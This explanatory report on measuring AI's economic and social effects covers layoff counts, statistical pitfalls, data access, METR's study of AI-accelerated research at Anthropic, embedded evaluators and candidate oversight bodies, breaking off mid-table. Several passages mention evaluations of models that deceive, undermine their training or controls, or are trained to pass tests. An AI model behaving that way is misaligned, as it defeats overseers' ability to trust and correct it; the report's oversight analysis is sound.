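A simple way to attribute job losses to AI is to count the layoffs that companies say it caused. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 through October 2026, an average of about 5,000 a month, although October's figure was about 1,200. *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes them as announced cuts, so the total depends on what companies choose to say.

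The 208,000 figure could be too high or too low. A company may prefer to blame AI because investors like that explanation better than falling sales. Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who regards AI as a convenient scapegoat and argues that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. Another company may avoid mentioning AI for fear of angering its staff.

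A layoff can also have two causes. For example, a company might cut 500 jobs during a downturn, 400 of which it would have cut anyway and 100 of which it could cut only because of AI. A count based on the company's press release would attribute either all 500 layoffs to AI or none. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, so the two causes may often occur together.

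Layoffs may be the wrong thing to count. If AI mainly reduces the hiring of young people, as the payroll data suggest, layoff counts will miss most of the people affected. Gizmodo's *AI is starting to show an impact in early career jobs* describes an Irish government report that also found changes mostly in hiring rather than layoffs. Under a proposed US law, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, large companies would have to tell the Labor Department how many layoffs were related to AI, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* (2026). This would make the count more complete, but companies would still have to judge which layoffs AI had caused.

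*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the 208,000 layoffs with Goldman's estimate of 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. Subtracting one from the other would not give AI's net effect on employment, because the construction jobs come from building the equipment that runs AI and would exist for a time even if the finished data centres were never used.

Building a data centre can raise a country's GDP before anyone has used it. GDP measures what a country produces, so imported equipment doesn't count towards it. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that buys foreign chips, the spending directly adds $30 million to GDP. That $30 million comes from investment and would be the same even if using AI made nobody more productive.

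### When AI affects the comparison group

Difference-in-differences gives the wrong answer if AI also changes the comparison group. For example, two competing firms might start with 100 employees each. One adopts AI, wins customers from the other and grows to 105 employees, while its rival shrinks to 95. The estimated effect is a gain of ten jobs, but total employment hasn't changed.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters cannot detect an effect that AI has equally on both groups. If graduate hiring fell by 4% at every firm because managers expected better models, the difference between the groups would be zero. Economists call this unmeasured common effect the "missing intercept".

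Humlum and Vestergaard checked for spillovers from chatbot adoption. Workers who didn't use chatbots fared about the same whether or not their employer encouraged chatbot use. The 11 exposed occupations kept a stable 20% share of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their pay. They also argue that an adopting firm can affect its competitors only if its own employment or pay changes, and they found no such change. These checks make large spillovers unlikely up to 2024. They are weaker evidence against hiring freezes based on expectations about AI, because those don't require anyone to adopt it.

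As AI adoption becomes universal, the estimated effect can shrink while the real effect grows. Suppose AI reduces junior jobs by 10% at any firm that uses it, and researchers compare two equally large groups of firms.

| | Adoption, high exposure | Adoption, low exposure | Estimated effect | True average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 20% | −6 points | −5% |
| Late | 100% | 90% | −1 point | −9.5% |

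Comparing whole regions or countries instead of firms accounts for some spillovers, because a job that moves between two firms in the same region no longer counts as a loss. But there are fewer regions than firms, they differ in more ways, and eventually they all use AI. Researchers can then compare regions that use AI heavily with those that use it lightly, or compare outcomes before and after better models arrived, but they no longer have a group without AI.

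### Mental health and the missing data

Outcomes outside the economy are even harder to trace to AI. If more teenagers report depression in the years after chatbots become popular, researchers could attribute the rise to AI only if several causal links held.

| Link | Data that exist | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers talk to chatbots more | Company logs and surveys | One person's use across several products, with a reliable age |
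| The conversations affect their mood, sleep or friendships | Short trials and questionnaires | Comparisons over years with similar teenagers who use chatbots less |
| Some become ill and seek help | Health records | A record of their chatbot use |
| National rates of depression change | Population surveys and health statistics | A way to separate AI from other causes, such as greater willingness to report symptoms |

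The largest gap is between records of chatbot use and records of illness. Chatbot companies don't generally have their users' medical records, and a doctor may never ask a patient about chatbots. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop argue in *Position* that assessing AI's impact accurately requires evidence that causally connects its use to its effects, which is one reason they want governments to link these records.

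National statistics alone could easily miss a serious harm. Suppose 10% of teenagers would have depression without heavy chatbot use, a fifth of all teenagers use chatbots heavily, and heavy use raises their risk to 12%. The national rate would then rise to 10.4%. A survey of 5,000 different teenagers each year would probably miss that rise, because its margin of error on the change is about 1.2 percentage points. In a country with a million teenagers, the rise would still mean 4,000 more teenagers with depression.

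Linking teenagers' chatbot use to their health records would make any association with depression easier to see, but teenagers may turn to chatbots because they are already unhappy. A change in access that doesn't depend on their mood would help researchers estimate the effect of chatbot use. For example, a chatbot company could introduce a night-time limit for teenagers in some regions before others. If clinic visits for depression fell from 50 to 47 per 1,000 teenagers in regions with the limit and rose from 50 to 51 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be four fewer visits per 1,000. This estimate would be too small if some teenagers switched to another company's chatbot, and clinic visits would not include anyone who never sought help.

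### Combining weak evidence

A single study is unlikely to settle whether AI caused a change in society, but several imperfect studies can change how confident readers should be that it did. One way to combine them is to estimate how much more likely each finding would be if AI were responsible than if it weren't.

Three findings from the payroll study fit the claim that AI caused a substantial part of the decline in young Americans' employment in exposed occupations: experienced workers didn't fall behind, the decline is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, and it is sharpest in the states that use Claude most. If we start with even odds and each finding is twice as likely when the claim is true, the odds rise to 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89%.

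That calculation treats the findings as independent, but all three come from ADP's clients. If those firms are unusual, all three findings could be misleading in the same way. A reader might decide that together they multiply the odds by only three, giving odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. The Danish result is evidence against the claim. If that result is half as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds fall to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. These multipliers are invented, and reasonable people would choose different ones, but writing them down shows where those people disagree.

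Evidence from a source with different weaknesses would add more than another pattern from the same payrolls. One such study, by the Census Bureau economist Lee Tucker, found that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, according to a review by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). After adjustment, though, some of these trends may have started earlier. Workplace trials show that AI can speed up some of the tasks that junior staff do, but they can't show the effect on employment, because a firm whose staff work faster may need fewer people or may win enough business to hire more.

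## Getting access to the data

Much of the evidence that would settle such disputes already exists, but different organisations hold it. ADP has the payroll records, for example, and AI companies know which businesses pay for their models. Other kinds of measurement have the same problem.

| Measurement | Data that are hard to get | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Field trial | Time, errors and AI use for each worker | Employers; application makers have usage logs |
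| Misuse uplift study | A model with its safeguards switched off | The developer |
| Usage monitoring | Conversations, and the kind of customer behind them | Developers, application makers and cloud hosts |
| Incident reporting | A full record of what the model did, and the amount of use | Developers and application makers |
| Long-run study | Years of AI use, matched to exam results or illness | Chatbot companies, schools and health services |
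| Society-wide analysis | Jobs and pay, matched to each firm's use of AI | Public agencies, payroll companies and employers |
| AI's effect on AI research | Scores of unreleased models, computing use and staffing | The developer alone |

Suppose the hospital's discharge-letter assistant leaves out a blood thinner. The developer of the underlying model may have the draft, but it can't see whether a doctor signed it. If the assistant runs through a cloud host, the developer may not even have the draft, because some hosts don't share customers' requests with the companies whose models they offer. The company that makes the assistant knows whether the doctor edited the draft. The hospital has the signed letter, and the family doctor learns that the patient later had a stroke.

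Researchers must match records three times to follow a letter from model to patient through these four organisations. If each match succeeds for 80% of letters, they can follow only about half of them (0.8³ = 0.51). The hospital could avoid much of this loss by requiring in the purchase contract that every letter keep the same reference number in all the records.

### What companies publish and share

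The easiest data to get are the figures that companies choose to publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in code per engineer, which METR's Thomas Kwa used to estimate researchers' output. Anthropic warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The warning is helpful, but readers still have only the measure that Anthropic selected.

Outside researchers also depend on the company to count correctly. In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative answer. METR thought the survey was weak evidence anyway, partly because the sample was small. It agreed that the risk was very low,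 but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

Releasing the conversations themselves would let researchers do their own counting. Academic researchers built WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations, by offering free use of OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share what they typed. These users may have avoided mentioning their health or their employer, so the collection probably understates the most private uses.

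### Secure rooms and protected queries

Statistics agencies have long let approved researchers analyse confidential records. In the United States, researchers work with Census Bureau records in secure facilities, and staff check the results before they leave. A chatbot company could give researchers access to conversations in the same way. Researchers could then define their own categories instead of accepting the company's, and an independent organisation hosting the data could match chatbot use to health records using coded identifiers. But this process is slow, and strangers would still be reading people's messages.

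A query system avoids that by returning answers without showing any records. One version, differential privacy, adds random noise to each answer. For a count in which each person appears at most once, a standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. Adding or removing one person then changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε.

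With ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.11, and the noise is smaller than 30 in 95% of cases. An error of 30 hardly matters in a count of 2,300 conversations about housing complaints, but it makes a count of 20 conversations about a dialysis alarm useless. This method therefore hides rare problems, as Clio's minimum group size does. The system must also limit repeated questions. A researcher who asked the same question 100 times and averaged the answers would cut the typical error to a tenth, but the factor would rise to e^10, or about 22,000, which is too high to protect anyone.

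### What the law can compel

Companies can withdraw voluntary access whenever they like. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a legal route to non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply through a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data safe. The regulator then sends the company a request. The company has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or its trade secrets. The detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025.

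Lawmakers adopted the Act weeks before ChatGPT's release, and it has no category for chatbots. The Act probably covers AI features inside services that the European Commission has already designated as very large, such as the summaries in Google Search or the chatbot Grok on X. A stand-alone chatbot is harder to classify because the Act defines a platform as a service that spreads users' information to the public, and a private conversation doesn't do that.

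ChatGPT's search feature could count as a search engine. OpenAI reported that it averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. But the duty starts only after the Commission designates a service, and at the end of 2025 the Commission was still considering whether to designate this one. A designation limited to search might also leave out every conversation in which ChatGPT doesn't search.

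Article 40 also covers only research on systemic risks in the EU, including risks to public health, minors and elections. A study of chatbots and teenage depression would qualify, but not one of whether chatbots make accountants faster. The EU AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models, but gives researchers no similar right.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

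None of these routes would show whether AI is speeding up the development of AI, because the relevant records stay inside AI companies. METR studied this question with Anthropic's cooperation from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute (the computing used to train models), headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

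METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen from March 2024 until then.

| Estimate | Rate compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
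| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

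METR offers two explanations for the lower figure for all developers, and readers have little basis for choosing between them. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the wider comparison is less informative about Anthropic's real progress.

METR tentatively credited about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, based on subjective judgment. If the pace of progress has doubled, it would have risen to about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher described trying many more ideas because AI saved a day or two of programming on each. Another thought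 hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, research as a whole might not speed up as much, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the result.

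The finding also covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. AP (2026) left out that restriction when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

### What outside testing would have missed

An outside tester can measure a model only after the company provides it. METR saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released, and the dates when most employees could start using them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that including these unreleased models makes it much harder to explain the data as a single jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise unchanged progress. Someone who looked only at public models could explain the data that way.

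Records of computing and staffing let METR test explanations for the trend, which it could not do with a benchmark. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold, while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

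A threshold can make even the small difference between 1.97 and 2 important. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to use the unreleased models. METR worked from scores that Anthropic had produced, so it could have missed a mistake like the misconfigured HealthBench tests at OpenAI.

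### What readers still can't check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether a finding depended on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

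As a result, readers can examine the argument from benchmarks but not much of the evidence behind METR's overall judgement. The 80% credited to AI is especially hard to assess, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That may be the most important claim for policy, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks.

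Anthropic said it made the redactions because the details could help other developers accelerate. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### The agreements with embedded evaluators

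An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its staff and data. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks, such as a model that misbehaves while staff are using it internally. Such tests also can't show whether the company's own monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but METR's findings support that conclusion.

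On October 15, 2026, near the end of METR's study, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff "employee-like" access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR will publish its risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and two have published enough detail to compare with METR's study at Anthropic.

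| | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR's study at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks | Four months | Eleven weeks |
| Question | Do OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour? | Do models try to undermine their own training or controls, or their successors'? | How much is AI speeding up research? |
| Access | A handful of models, including at least one internal one; selected tests and transcripts | Scoped access across training, tests and internal use | Internal records and interviews; no use of unreleased models |
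| Publication | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Public reports that can explain the limits on the work | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves individual staff and decides on any request for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment. It can appeal disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

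The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. If METR had accepted the same term at Anthropic, it could not have shown the public how unreleased models changed the trend. But Transluce can use an internal model directly, which METR did not do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential to its agreement.

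In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but considers Altman's promise unmet. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

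Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. According to OpenAI, the Associated Press reported, they had broken rules on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. Outsiders can't judge between these accounts without seeing the messages. Either way, other employees may now tell evaluators less unless they know exactly what they may discuss. OpenAI's protocols for the November agreements include a section on discussions with employees.

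### Why access is not yet evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) was published after leading companies had promised to give evaluators access, and discusses how to make the results useful. An evaluator can spend months inside a company and still produce no evidence that would convince a sceptic.

The company may choose what the evaluator sees. Suppose an evaluator draws 300 transcripts at random from a million and finds no serious misbehaviour. The evaluator can then be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. If the company had picked the 300, the evaluator could infer almost nothing about the rest from the same result. Transluce's agreement gives it "select" internal evaluations, so Transluce will need to explain in its report who selected them and how.

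Another problem is that nobody has agreed what the evidence should look like. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing and verifying AI companies, because they don't make standard claims about risk that someone could check. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a company may have trained its model to do well on the existing tests. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, concludes that safety standards can't develop if everyone must rely on opaque judgement. Readers of METR's report six weeks later had to rely on that kind of judgement.

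An evaluator could reduce the problem by publishing its questions, measures and thresholds before it gets access to the data, as in a registered trial. For example, METR could have announced that it would call progress "doubled" only if the lower end of the interval exceeded 1.5. Readers still couldn't see the data, but they would know that METR had chosen its test before seeing the results.

### Weighing secrecy against verification

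Privacy is a strong reason to restrict access to conversation logs, but a weak one for computing budgets and benchmark scores, which contain nothing about users. Rules written for one kind of data can therefore be wrong for the other, and a company that cites privacy as a reason to withhold data should have to say whose privacy it is protecting.

Trade secrecy is harder to dismiss as a reason for withholding information. When Anthropic wrote its first report on sabotage risk in 2025, it showed METR drafts with and without redactions, and revised the report during the review (METR, 2025). Publishing a detail of Anthropic's training methods could increase the danger METR was assessing if it helped a less careful competitor move faster. But redacting that detail also protects Anthropic's business, and an outsider can't tell which motive decided a given case. An evaluator who sees both versions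 can at least judge what is missing.

Security is a reason to limit how many people have access. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March and probed its systems in May, trying among other things to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses. If ten evaluators each had a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 18%. Keeping the data on the company's own devices and premises, as OpenAI does, lowers that risk but gives the company more control over the work.

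A redacted finding can be checked without complete publication. A second team could read the same evidence and report whether it reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's board committee will see Transluce's full report, though the committee is part of the organisation under assessment. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would give lawmakers the evidence without necessarily making it public. Companies could also agree to lift each redaction after a fixed period. Training figures from early 2025 should be much less useful to a competitor in 2027, but readers could still use them to check whether METR had read them correctly.

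## Deciding who should do the measuring

METR could study research at Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed, and Anthropic decided how much readers would see. A government body could be given the power to demand the same records, but it might lack METR's skill or answer to a politician who wants a particular result. Every organisation that could measure AI's effects has some weakness, such as limited access, skill or independence, and how much it matters depends on the question being studied.

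### Criteria and candidates

A body that measures AI's effects needs:

- access to records of how people use AI and what happens afterwards
- independence from anyone who would gain or lose from the answer
- skill in AI and in the relevant kind of study, such as a trial or a survey
- legal power to demand data when the holder refuses
- funding steady enough to outlast a long study or an unwelcome finding
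- the trust of people who will never read its methods

The ratings below are rough, and reasonable people would change some of them.

| Candidate | Access | Independence | Skill | Legal power | Steady funding | Public trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Strong for use, weak for outcomes | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| Organisations that use AI | Strong for outcomes at their own sites | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial |
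| Independent non-profits | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| Universities | Weak | Strong | Strong for studies of people | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| US institute (CAISI) | Partial | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| UK AI Security Institute | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial |
| Statistical agencies | Strong for jobs, weak for AI use | Partial | Strong for surveys | Partial | Partial | Strong |
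| Sector regulators | Strong in their sector | Partial | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| An international body | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial |

Adding up each row would be misleading, because a strength in one column can't always make up for a weakness in another. A university that can't see any conversations won't learn what teenagers ask chatbots, however much people trust it.

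The independence of non-profits is hard to judge. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. Evaluators can also have commitments of their own. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties don't make a measurement wrong, but readers who think an evaluator expected to find danger may dismiss its findings.

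Statistical agencies usually publish on dates fixed in advance, whether or not the government likes the figures. Politicians don't always respect this, which lowers the agencies' rating for independence. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. In 2026, an executive order changed the wording of the Census Bureau's AI question. Neither event shows that anyone altered a number, but some readers will now be less inclined to believe a future report that AI has eliminated few jobs.

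An international body would have the least access to data, since it would depend on governments that often lack it themselves. It could still help countries agree on definitions. Countries can compare unemployment rates because most of them follow the International Labour Organization's definition, but there is no similar shared definition of a business that "uses AI".

### The American and British institutes

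The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST. Its June 2025 mandate makes it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing, with a focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Rao and colleagues wrote their monitoring report for CAISI, but measuring AI's effect on jobs or schools was never CAISI's main task.

The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center receives $10 million a year, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. One director lasted only days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the head of NIST became acting director.

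Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think it could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, so the rating for independence is weak even without evidence that anyone has changed a result.

The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget, roughly $80 million a year. The UK government set it up in 2023 without the power to demand access to models, so it tests them by agreement with developers. It has also run large studies of people. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues at the institute and several universities ran experiments with nearly 77,000 participants. However, the institute's mandate now centres on security,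 and it belongs to a government department that also wants AI companies to invest in Britain.

### Who favours which arrangement

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone and Clark argue that governments should build their own capacity to continuously measure AI's abilities and effects, because ordinary policymaking is too slow to keep up. Clark co-founded Anthropic that year. In their 2024 proposal for linked records, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop also argue that governments should lead.

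Governments can lead this work without doing all of it themselves. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) want regulators to make companies give access to outside assessors and vetted researchers, and want governments to fund research. They point to the UK's Office for National Statistics, which receives anonymised payment data from card providers and publishes it for economic research. AI companies could similarly supply figures on how much each industry uses their products. Stein and Dunlop also warn that a government able to scan people's chats could limit political freedom, which is a strong reason to give it totals but not conversations.

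Governments also buy things slowly. Suppose a ministry takes nine months to hire a team for a year-long trial. If the contract names the newest model when hiring begins, the team will report on a model that is 21 months old. The ministry could test a newer model by specifying "the best model available on the first day of the trial".

In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, says he prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. OpenAI has endorsed a plan for mandatory third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Competition could bring in skilled people faster than civil service hiring. But if companies choose and pay their own verifiers, lenient verifiers may get the most business.

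Pollution audits provide good experimental evidence of this problem. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, while independent checks found that 59% did. The researchers randomly placed some plants under a different system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. AI behaviour is harder to measure than pollution, which probably gives auditors more room to interpret results in a company's favour.

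The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch. This is plausible for testing frontier models, but less so for measuring effects in thousands of hospitals and offices, where one government team would soon have too few people.

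A third approach relies on existing regulators, as the UK government proposed in a 2023 white paper. A medicines regulator can already recognize a serious dosing error and demand records from a manufacturer. But a general chatbot gives medical, legal and financial advice, so if one fault affects all three, each regulator might see only a small part of it.

Regulators can also come to depend on the companies they oversee. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional committee found that some of those employees had failed to pass on important information. Putting government employees inside a company avoids this conflict of interest. But they could still become reluctant to criticise people they work with every day, or who might hire them later, so an agency should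 rotate them.

### The FDA's Sentinel system

In 2007, Congress told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to build a system for studying the safety of medicines already on sale, using the records of at least 100 million people. The system, Sentinel, began as a pilot and became a full system in 2016. Insurers and health organisations keep their own records but convert them to a common format. When the FDA has a question, a coordinating centre writes one program and sends it to the organisations, which run it on their own computers and usually return only totals. The centre then combines the totals.

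This can reveal harms too rare for a trial to detect. The FDA approved the rotavirus vaccine RotaTeq after a trial of about 70,000 infants, half of whom received the vaccine. In *Intussusception Risk after Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (2014), Yih and colleagues used the Sentinel pilot to estimate that the first dose caused about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, per 100,000 infants. At that rate, the trial's 35,000 or so vaccinated infants would have had about half an extra case between them. The FDA added the finding to the vaccine's label.

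The blood thinner dabigatran is another case that shows the risk of relying on a quick answer. After it went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of bleeding. An early query found 1.6 stomach and intestinal bleeds per 100,000 days of use, compared with 3.5 for the older drug warfarin, which suggested that publicity explained many of the reports. But the query did little to adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. A later FDA study of about 134,000 older patients adjusted for these differences and found more stomach and intestinal bleeds with dabigatran than with warfarin, though fewer strokes and fewer bleeds in the brain.

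The FDA often can't use Sentinel to answer a safety question. In a 2023 review of Sentinel's first six years, Maro and colleagues count 133 safety concerns that the FDA used it to examine and 197 for which the FDA judged it insufficient. When Sentinel is insufficient, the FDA can order the manufacturer to do a study. No agency has a comparable general power over AI products.

Several chatbot companies could run the same counting program and return weekly totals, such as the number of conversations about medicine doses, without handing over any messages. They would first need a common data format. Health insurers already had one, partly because they pay claims by standard codes.

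The larger obstacle is that an insurer's records show both the drug and the later diagnosis, whereas a chatbot company has only the conversation. A Sentinel for AI would therefore work best in organisations that record both the use of AI and what happened afterwards, such as a hospital that knows which letters an AI drafted and which patients came back.

### Transport accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but doesn't regulate anyone, so it can criticise the regulator as freely as the airline. Its investigators secure the wreckage and flight recorders, and can compel companies to hand over evidence. Engineers from the manufacturer and the airline help establish the facts, because they know the aircraft best. The NTSB excludes lawyers and insurers, and decides on the probable cause itself. It publishes the factual record and its recommendations.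 Nobody can use its report as evidence in US lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information.

Stein and Dunlop write that accident investigation boards have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. Deaths did fall, but engines, navigation and pilot training improved over the same decades, so we can't tell from the trend how much the investigators contributed. Individual cases are more convincing. After a Boeing 747 exploded near New York in 1996, investigators traced the cause to vapour in a fuel tank, and the regulator eventually required airlines to make such tanks less flammable.

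That rule took until 2008 because the NTSB can only recommend changes. After an accident in 1969, it first called for automatic systems to stop trains from colliding, and US railways finished installing them on the required lines in 2020.

An investigator of AI incidents would need the same power to secure records, starting with logs that a company might otherwise delete after 30 days. It should also be separate from whoever approved the model. Letting the developer's engineers help establish the facts, but not draw the conclusion, would suit AI particularly well, because outsiders may not know how a product's filters and tools fit together. The method suits distinct events, such as an agent breaking into a company's systems, but would be little help with falling graduate recruitment, which is not a single event.

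### What US policy now provides

In September 2026, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord. A task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was then given 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that under the accord, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for completing the audits. Each company hires its own auditor, the arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

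Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
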